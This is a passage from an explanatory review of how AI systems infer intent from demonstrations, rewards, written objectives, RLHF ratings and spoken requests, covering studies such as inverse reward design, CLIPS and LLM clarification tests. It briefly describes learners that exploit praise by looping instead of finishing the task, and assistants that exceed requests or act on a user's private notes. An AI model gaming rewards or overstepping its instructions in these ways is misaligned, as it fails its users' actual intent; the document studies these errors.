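Detecting a mismatch is only useful if the observer then acts differently. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested three language models from 2025 on instructions for building with blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, as in "stack two blocks" after a stack of blue ones. One speaker, Pia, left out only details that the builder could infer from the previous step. The other, Lisa, left out just as much, but the obvious inference was wrong in eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. The builder saw the intended structure after each attempt.

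Asked to rate their confidence from 1 to 4, all three models were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions, by 0.6 for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. In a second version, the models gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could ask a question at a loss of 5. Asking is then the better choice whenever the obvious inference is less than 75% likely to be right, so the best policy is to always ask Lisa and never ask Pia. On the incomplete instructions, that policy would earn 180 points, compared with 120 for always asking and 80 for always making the obvious inference.

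| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this policy. GPT-5.1 had distinguished between the speakers most clearly, yet it asked almost no questions. The other two questioned Pia nearly as often as they questioned Lisa. In a related experiment with people, the 40 who asked questions did so in 37.1% of Lisa's rounds and 27.5% of Pia's, although their questions were never answered.

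In the version with confidence ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro also carried its distrust over from Lisa to Pia and never fully regained trust, which was unusual among people. All three models said afterwards that Pia had been easier to follow, but they wrongly explained this by saying that Lisa left out more information. They had noticed a problem with Lisa's instructions but had not worked out that it came from their own assumption about what she meant by leaving things out.

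## Rewards, ratings and stated objectives given in order to teach

A principal can also train a system by praising it, writing down an objective for it or rating its answers. She may simply be reacting, or she may choose the praise, objective or rating for what it will teach the system. The difference between doing and showing therefore matters here as much as it does for demonstrations.

### Praise as a message

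A woman who wants her dog to walk to the house along a path and keep off the flower beds might praise him for each correct step. She may mean the praise as an incentive, so that he repeats the step to get more, or as a message that the step was right. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a task designed to find out whether people mean such rewards as incentives or as messages.

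The task uses a three-by-three grid. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares are garden. Suppose the owner gives one point for each correct step and takes one away for each wrong step. Going straight home earns 4 points. But the dog could instead go up twice and right once, then down through two garden squares and left to the start. He would gain 4 points for correct steps, including the step out of the garden, and lose 2 for stepping on garden squares. He ends up 2 points ahead and back where he began, so a dog that only wanted points would keep going round. Even if the day ended after ten steps, he would earn more by walking one lap before going home, for a total of 6 points.

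A learner that treats praise as a message infers which route the owner has in mind:

probability that a route is the target ∝ chance of all the feedback so far, if that route were the target × prior

Once this learner knows the route, another lap would tell it nothing new, so it goes into the house.

In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 virtual dogs take one step and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The feedback from 36 of them would have given a dog a net reward for walking in at least one loop, judging by their own answers about what dogs like. They seem to have understood the incentives, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Another 80 people used a scale with either only physical or only spoken rewards and punishments, and the results were about the same.

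People used praise in different ways, though. Sixteen of the 39 tended to praise a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. A learner that took this as praise for the step would learn to walk away from the house, so it also needs to know what the praise refers to.

In three later experiments with 180 people each, people taught programs that actually learned from them. The learner appeared as a dog or a four-year-old boy. All the programs learned to stay on the path. Programs that treated feedback as messages usually completed the route, while those that tried to collect as much praise as possible often stayed outside collecting it. People did not reduce the praise that these programs were exploiting. Programs that were better at collecting praise tended to be harder to teach.

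Simulated teachers who gave praise only for entering the house, and punished wrong turns, could teach every kind of program. People could have done the same, but they kept praising the steps along the way, though less as a dog improved. A learner that treated the amount of praise as a measure of how good a step was would wrongly conclude from this decline that the step had become worse.

The experiments did not test people who thought they were training a robot, so the habit might be weaker in them. People also seem to expect others to interpret punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment that communicated something to work as well as a harmful one.

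### Objectives written for particular situations

Instead of praising each step, an engineer can write the reward function herself. A machine that takes it literally will follow it everywhere, including in places she never thought about. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence of what she wants, chosen for the situations she had in mind:

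chance of writing an objective ∝ e^(β × true reward from the behaviour it produces in those situations)

The robot then works back to what she really wants with Bayes' rule, as an observer of actions would.

In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to cross grass and dirt. Suppose her test ground has a six-step dirt route and a four-step shortcut with two steps on grass. Each step carries a penalty of 1, plus 3 more on grass if she minds the robot walking there, and β is 1. She can write an objective that penalises grass or one that ignores it.

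| | Alice minds grass | Alice does not mind grass |
|---|---|---|
| True cost if she penalises grass (robot takes the dirt route) | 6 | 6 |
| True cost if she ignores grass (robot takes the shortcut) | 10 | 4 |
| Chance that she writes the penalty | 0.98 | 0.12 |

If the robot starts at even odds and finds a penalty for grass, it becomes 89% sure that she minds grass.

Now suppose the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered and her objective does not mention. The test ground had no lava, so a lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. Alice was therefore equally likely to leave the penalty out whether or not she would mind the robot driving into lava. The robot should be as unsure about lava as it was before Alice gave it the objective, whereas a robot that took the objective literally would have no reason to avoid lava.

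The adult with the squeaking toy presumably knew about the parts she left out, but Alice had not thought about lava. So the robot has to know which situations the designer considered. If Alice had left lava out because she knew it was harmless, this robot would be too cautious.

A robot that is unsure whether lava is good or bad can still drive through it. If it treats the two as equally likely and plans for the average, lava counts as zero and gives it no reason to go around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample several reward functions that fit the evidence and choose the path with the best worst case. In their simulations, this robot drove into lava less often than one that took the objective literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava sensor and used only raw measurements of each square, though it did worse if a program had first labelled every square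 as dirt, grass or target.

A robot like this also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about them. The tests used simulated designers, so they do not show how well the formula describes real ones. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applies the same inference to objectives that people write separately for several environments, and reports that this is less work for them and gives better results than writing one objective for all the environments.

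### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this way of thinking to nearly every signal that a robot can learn from. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, and each option as standing for some behaviour of the robot:

chance of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × reward of the behaviour it stands for)

| Signal | Options the person chose from | Behaviour the choice stands for |
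|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path she could have shown | The path she showed |
| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | The one she picked |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |
| Written objective | Every objective she could have written | What the robot would do with it in training |

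When a person switches off a robot, it can infer that she would rather it stopped than carried on. If she could also have corrected its movement, the robot can learn from the fact that she did not. But people rarely list the options they considered, so the robot may be wrong about what those options were.

Jeon and colleagues point out that people communicate some of this information on purpose and leak the rest. Someone who switches off a robot in a panic is not trying to teach it, though it can learn from what she did. Their formula can cover both cases because it depends only on the behaviour an option stands for. It therefore treats a person who gives a demonstration or a comparison as acting rather than teaching.

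The table's last row is partly an exception, because the engineer chooses her objective by considering how the robot will respond to it. But she cares about how the robot behaves in training, not what it infers.

To describe someone who is showing, we can add the teacher's weight on the lesson, w, from the model of the father tying his daughter's shoes:

chance of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × (reward of the behaviour it stands for + w × rise in the robot's probability of the truth))

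When w is zero, this is Jeon and colleagues' formula. With a larger w, she may choose an option she likes less because it teaches more. A robot can misread her by assuming a w that is too high or too low, and the ranking theorem establishes which error is worse. The wish to teach also makes signals depend on one another. Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that each one depends only on what the person wants. But someone who praises a dog less as it improves is also responding to what the dog has already learned.

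### Ratings as reports of preference

Developers often train language models on comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers and picks one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the picks, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard model of a comparison, the chance that the rater picks answer A depends only on how much more she likes it:

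chance of picking A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

This is a keyhole assumption, since it leaves out any thought she gives to what the system will learn from her choice.

A single choice shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so the model infers the strength from how consistently people choose. With β at 1, someone who prefers answer A to answer B by one unit picks A 73% of the time. But someone who wants the system to learn this preference may pick A nearly every time. If she picks it 95 times out of 100, the model would infer a difference of 2.9 units, almost three times the true one. The system may then give up too much of something else, such as accuracy, to produce answers like A.

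She may also choose an answer that she likes less. Suppose she wants answers of about 200 words from a system that usually writes 400, and has to choose between one of 50 words and one of 300. The longer one is closer to what she wants, but she may pick the shorter one to push the system to write less. Under the standard model, her choice means that she prefers 50 words to 300. A pragmatic observer might recognize the push, but would also mistake an honest preference for very short answers for an exaggeration.

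A rater who follows guidelines creates a different problem. If the guidelines tell her to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, her choices show what the guidelines' author wants. That is fine if the author is the principal and nobody presents the result as what raters like. Guidelines are also written objectives, so the reasoning about lava applies to them. An author thinking of short factual questions may not have meant the rule to cover a request for a detailed explanation.

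### Raters who compete to steer a system

Raters may also exaggerate because other people are rating the same system. Suppose five people want its formality set at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a scale of 100, and the developer uses the average, 40. If the last person says 100 instead of 60, the average rises to 48, which suits her better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a system she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. A looser version allows a small gain. Using the middle report instead of the average would be strategyproof here, because it stays at 40 when she exaggerates, but this method ignores how far the other four reports are from the middle one.

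The person who wanted 200-word answers also exaggerated, but she would have done so even if she were the only rater. She wanted to correct the system, while the person who reported 100 wanted to outweigh the other raters. Their ratings could look the same, so a developer might have to ask people why they chose them.

### Evidence about real raters

Very few experiments seem to have tested whether people who rate language models try to teach or steer them. The closest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Treiman, Ho and Kool, in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), found that people gave up money to teach an AI system to be fair.

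Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies using a game in which people could accept or reject offers of money. Players changed their behaviour to instil the habits they wanted in an AI system. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. A system that treated a rejected offer as a plain choice about money would misjudge how much these people cared about money. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers used three more experiments with this game to examine how much people deliberate when they train AI. The players were teaching by example with their own money at stake, so the results may not carry over to paid raters who compare paragraphs.

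Another objection to the standard model, raised in two papers from 2026, is that a rating may not express a settled preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are present. In two sets of ratings, they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it would not average out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on whose ratings count, though this doesn't show that the remaining raters are right, since a person can be consistently careless.

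*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can change what raters notice, tolerate and reward. If the conditions push many raters the same way, the reward model learns the shift as if it were a preference, and training the language model against that reward model can amplify it. The paper offers a framework for auditing such data and does not claim that any particular deployed model has been affected. A tired rater who picks the answer that is easier to check is neither teaching nor reporting what she likes, so neither a literal nor a pragmatic observer would correct the mistake.

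## Interpreting requests made in words

People who make requests are nearly always trying to tell the system something, which is not always true of people who rate answers. In Grice's analysis, a request works only if the hearer recognises that the speaker wants something from him. *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts* gives the example of a man who says "My toe is turning blue" to someone standing on it. He has told that person to get off only once the person understands why he said it. If someone knocks a door by accident and it slams, the noise communicates nothing, because he did not mean anything by it.

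People often leave much of what they want unsaid. Sidner and Israel note in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* that a speaker may just state a goal and expect a response that meets it. The hearer then has to infer what to do, much as an observer infers a goal from someone's steps.

### The clerk at the railway station

James Allen studied transcripts of conversations at an information booth in a Toronto railway station. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, gives a typical exchange. A traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk answers "3:15 at gate 7". The traveller had not asked about the gate, but the clerk presumably realised that he wanted to board the train and would need to know where to go.

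Allen wrote a program that played the clerk. It treats an utterance as an action, which has conditions and effects just as buying a ticket does. The program works roughly as follows:

1. It identifies the literal act, here a request to tell the traveller the departure time.
2. It works back to a plan. Someone who wants an action done probably wants its effects, and someone who wants the conditions for an action probably wants to do the action. So the traveller wants to know the time in order to be at the train when it leaves, and wants to be there in order to board.
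3. It searches the plan for obstacles, meaning goals that the traveller can't easily achieve without help.
4. It gives an answer that removes them.

These rules only produce possible plans. A person who wants to know whether something is true may hope that it is or that it isn't. The program therefore rates the plans, marking down any that include an action that is impossible or whose effects the speaker already has.

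The same approach works on sentence fragments. In *A Plan Recognition Model for Clarification Subdialogues*, Litman and Allen analyse a real conversation that began with a passenger saying only "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" Their program considers two plans, boarding a train and meeting one. The passenger can't be meeting this train, because it doesn't arrive in Toronto. To board it, he has to buy a ticket, go to the right place at the right time and get on. He has already mentioned the time, so he must be asking for the place. The real clerk did tell him the gate.

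The passenger then asked where the gate was. Litman and Allen treat the question as a plan about the first plan, since its purpose is to learn something he needs to know to board. The program stacks the new plan on top of the old one, so that the conversation can return to the train once he knows the way.

### What the speaker meant and what the hearer worked out

The clerk's answer about gate 7 went beyond what the traveller had asked for. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, show that a hearer needs to distinguish what a speaker is asking for from what the hearer adds to be helpful. Suppose a woman asks the clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" and he tells her the time. He may think she wanted only a yes or no and add the time to be helpful. Or he may think she meant him to realise that she wanted the time.

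If a woman asks a man "Do you know what time it is?", she may be asking only whether he knows, or she may be asking him for the time. His answer is the same in both cases unless he can't give her the time. Then "no" is a complete answer if she asked only whether he knew, but if she was asking for the time, he also owes her a reason for not giving it.

To handle this, the program has two versions of each rule. In the simple version, if the clerk believes that the speaker wants an action done, he may conclude that she wants its effects. In the extended version, if he believes that she wants him to recognise that she wants the action done, he may conclude that she wants him to recognise that she wants its effects. The simple version is keyhole recognition applied to speech, and the extended version is intended recognition. The program can apply both to the same sentence.

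In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, Perrault and Allen's program favours the intended reading over the literal one unless the extended rules lead to several incompatible conclusions. In that case, the speaker couldn't have relied on the hearer to pick the right one, so the program goes back to the literal reading.

They illustrate this with questions about a late train called the Rapido. "Do you believe that the Rapido is late?" could come from someone who wants the hearer to believe it or from someone who wants him not to. Neither is more likely, so the program takes it as a plain question. But asking "Do you know that the Rapido is late?" could not keep the hearer from knowing it. The only sensible purpose left is to inform him, so the program takes the question as a statement.

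The program has no good way to take account of exact wording. Perrault and Allen admit that it treats "Can you reach the salt?" and "Are you able to reach the salt?" alike, although normally only the first is a request. An interviewer who asks each job applicant "Can you write a sort/merge program?" is asking about ability, but to interpret the question that way, the program would have to give a lot of weight to what people usually want in interviews. Later work by Hinkelman and Allen, which Blaylock describes, used clues in the wording to rule out readings early. "Can you speak Spanish?" may be a question about ability or a request to switch languages, but with "please" at the end it can only be a request.

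Later theories relied more on what speakers intend their partners to recognise. Grosz and Sidner (1986), in *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse*, explained the coherence of conversation mainly through intentions. Lochbaum, in *An Algorithm for Plan Recognition in Collaborative Discourse*, argues that a model of plan recognition in conversation must be based on intended recognition. Lochbaum criticises Kautz's theory as a model for conversation because it assumes the actor doesn't know about the observer.

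In Lochbaum's example, Joe tells Pam that he wants to lift a piano, and that he will pick up one end and she should pick up the other. Since they are working together, Pam can assume that any action Joe mentions is part of lifting the piano unless he indicates otherwise. She doesn't have to consider other reasons he might have for touching it. She couldn't assume this if she were watching him through a window.

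Lochbaum's program also keeps Joe's beliefs separate from Pam's and allows that either may be wrong. According to Blaylock, Martha Pollack had similarly argued that a system giving advice should model what users believe about how to reach their goals, so that it can correct them instead of just failing to recognise their plans. Blaylock also describes Lance Ramshaw's proposal to distinguish remarks that explore a possible course of action from remarks meant to carry it out. For instance, a customer who asks how to close an account may only want to know what it would involve.

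### What a speaker could have said

Perrault and Allen's program chooses between readings by rating them with rules of thumb. The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, uses probabilities instead. It applies to words the same chain of reasoning that a pragmatic observer applies to demonstrations.

Suppose a speaker and a listener can see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only one word. A literal listener rules out the objects that the word doesn't fit and divides the probability equally among the rest.

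| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "Square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "Circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that it would lead this listener to the right object. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally likely to work, so she says "blue" half the time. If she means the blue circle, "circle" is twice as likely to work as "blue", so she says "blue" a third of the time.

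A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" works back from these choices:

probability of the blue square = 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

He thinks the square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The model can include the exponent α from the formula for choosing examples, which sets how strongly the speaker favours the better word. The calculation above uses α = 1. With α = 4, she would say "blue" for the circle only about 6% of the time, and the probability of the square would rise to 0.89.

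The inference depends on the listener knowing which words the speaker had available. If the speaker has never learned the word "circle", she has to say "blue" whenever she means the circle. A listener who knows this should give the circle a probability of two thirds, which reverses the earlier interpretation of "blue".

The speaker's earlier actions matter too. If she has been walking towards the circle, the listener might think it twice as likely as the square before she speaks. On hearing "blue", he would still favour the circle, with probability 0.57, even though her choice of word is evidence for the square.

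### Combining words with actions

Blaylock gives an example of a question whose meaning depends almost entirely on the situation. A man asks a robot, "Do you have a watch?" If he has just looked at his bare wrist, he wants the time. If he and a friend have been arguing about what watches robots wear, he wants to know the make. If they are trapped in a burning room and he is collecting parts for an invention, he wants the watch itself, and "yes" is an adequate answer for now.

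To combine the two kinds of evidence, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS. It assumes that the person has a goal, plans what both she and the assistant should do to reach it, and carries out her own part with some noise. Now and then she asks for help by naming a few important steps from the plan. CLIPS then calculates:

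probability of a goal ∝ prior × chance of her actions × chance of her words

Both chances depend on the plan she would have made for that goal. A request can be phrased in too many ways to list, so a language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words to request each planned step, or set of steps. The assistant then acts to minimize the expected cost of reaching her goal.

Because the plan covers both partners, an assistant that counted its own actions as evidence would take the fact that it has stood still so far as a sign that her goal needs no help from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore have it infer her goal only from what she does and says.

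Unlike the speaker in the reference game, the person in this model picks at random which important steps to mention, so CLIPS concludes little from the steps she leaves out. This helps when instructions are incomplete. In one test, a player asks for a red key but needs two to reach her gem. CLIPS fetches both, whereas a listener who assumed she had mentioned everything she needed would fetch only one.

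The researchers wrote 30 problems for a game in which players collect gems from behind locked doors, and 25 for a simulated household. In one household problem, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only their actions, with assistants that took the words literally, and with GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images. They also gave the gem problems to 100 people, each of whom judged 15.

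| Method | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Share of the right help chosen, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household | Share of the right help chosen, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 100% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 83% | 0.37 | 96% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 0.25 | 84% |
| Literal reading of the words | – | 47% or 54% | – | 70% |
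| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | 0.67 | 85% | Not tested | Not tested |

Words helped more than actions, as expected if requests are the clearer signal, but using both worked better than using either alone. In the household, the words-only version chose a lot of unneeded help. Only 59% of its choices were right, compared with 87% for CLIPS, although it did almost as well as CLIPS in the last column. In the gem game, the other methods that produced full plans took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS to reach the goal.

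CLIPS also came close to people's judgements. Its probabilities for the gems correlated at 0.93 with their average answers. GPT-4V did worst, but it saw only the last frame of each scene, and the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

The tests suited CLIPS in some ways. The person it helped was a simulation that followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes, and the researchers had listed every possible goal in advance. CLIPS checks each one in turn, which would take too long if there were very many goals.

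It also can't ask questions. When it is unsure, it looks for help that would be useful either way. In one problem, a player asks it to unlock a red door when there are two, and it unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that later versions should plan to gather information, eventually by asking clarifying questions.

### Requests made to language models

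A general-purpose assistant can't list its user's possible goals, since people ask it for everything from recipes to tax advice. Companies give their models written rules on how to interpret requests. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who wants a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. A user who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. In the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI likewise tells its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording.

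Rules like these leave the model to decide when it knows enough to act and when to ask. The 2025 models in the block-building tests by Bila and colleagues did this poorly. Perrault and Allen's exception suggests one standard for asking. A speaker who leaves something out on purpose is relying on the hearer to fill it in. If the hearer finds two equally good ways to do so, either the speaker misjudged what the hearer could infer or the hearer has missed something, so the hearer has a reason to ask.

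A system doesn't always need to ask what an ambiguous request means. Blaylock describes a proposal by Van Beek and Cohen that a system should first check whether the ambiguity affects its answer. If the best reply would be the same whatever the user meant, the system can give it. If there are only a few possibilities, one reply may cover them all. A question is worth asking when neither option works, but a system that asks too often will disrupt the conversation. If someone asks for a word that means "happy", the system can give a short list, but if someone asks it to delete "the old version" of a file that has three older versions, it should probably ask which one.

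People also often wait for more evidence before settling on a specific interpretation. In an experiment by Schmidt and others, also described by Blaylock, people read about someone's actions one at a time and said what they thought he was doing. They usually gave a single guess and kept it vague when they lacked details, for example that John was getting something to eat. When a later action didn't fit, they revised the guess. An assistant working on a long task could do the same, starting with the steps that every interpretation of the request requires.

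### Users who write for the machine

Users also have ideas about how the machine will interpret what they say. When callers tried automated timetable services in the 1980s, some cut their requests down to keywords, while others became wordier than they would have been with a human clerk.

How a person chooses her words affects what an assistant can conclude from them. Someone used to search engines may always type only a colour. She would type "blue" for both the blue square and the blue circle, so the assistant should still treat the two as equally likely and not favour the square. If it assumes that she chose her words as she would for an attentive person, it will read meaning into omissions that come from habit.

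Extra words in a request can mislead an assistant. A user whose assistant once ignored a word limit may put the limit in capitals and repeat it next time. This is intended recognition, in a sense, because she has shaped the request for its reader. But the emphasis reflects what she expects the assistant to overlook, which may not be what matters most to her. An assistant that cuts essential information to stay ten words under the limit has taken the emphasis too literally.

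### Three mistakes an assistant can make

An assistant can ignore something that the user deliberately signalled. The classic case is answering "yes" to "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" A more common one today may be the user who asks an assistant to correct only the spelling in a letter and gets it back with a new opening paragraph. The addition might look generous, but she wrote "only" to rule out such changes.

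An assistant can also find a signal where the user meant none. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of a report and mentions sales and staffing, and the assistant leaves out a safety warning because she didn't ask about it. That would be reasonable if she knew about the warning. But if she hadn't read the report, the assistant can conclude nothing from her not mentioning it, as with Alice and the lava.

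In a milder version from Perrault and Allen, a customer in a shop asks where the steaks are and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has correctly inferred that the customer wants steaks, but the customer may have meant to fetch them himself. This does no harm, because the clerk asked before wrapping anything.

Finally, an assistant can take a private trace, something the user did or wrote for her own purposes, as an instruction. This is easiest when the assistant sees her actions as well as her messages. Barzilay (2004), in *Dialogue Systems*, describes an email assistant that watches the user's actions on the screen. Without plan recognition, the user has to announce what she is doing six times, for example by saying that she wants to read a message. With it, the assistant infers these things from her clicks. It asks about her purpose only once, when she addresses a new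 message to Dan after reading one from Chuck and it can't tell whether the two messages are connected.

When she finishes writing, the assistant offers to send, cancel or save the message, and she asks to save it. If the assistant had treated a finished, addressed message as an instruction to send, it would have sent Dan something she wanted to keep as a draft. Her clicks were good evidence of what she was working on, but she hadn't meant them as instructions to the assistant.

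The same applies to text that the assistant comes across while working. A user who asks it to tidy her notes may have written "cancel gym?" to herself in one of them. The assistant may reasonably infer that she is thinking of leaving the gym, and might offer to help, but she has not asked it to cancel her membership.

Private traces are still useful for interpreting a request. After the person asked for forks, the household assistant used the three plates to work out how many to bring. Allen and Perrault's two versions of each rule suggest how an assistant could use such evidence safely. It would record whether the user meant it to draw each conclusion or it had inferred the conclusion on its own. It could then act on the intended conclusions and treat its own inferences as grounds for an offer or a question, at least when the action would be hard to undo.
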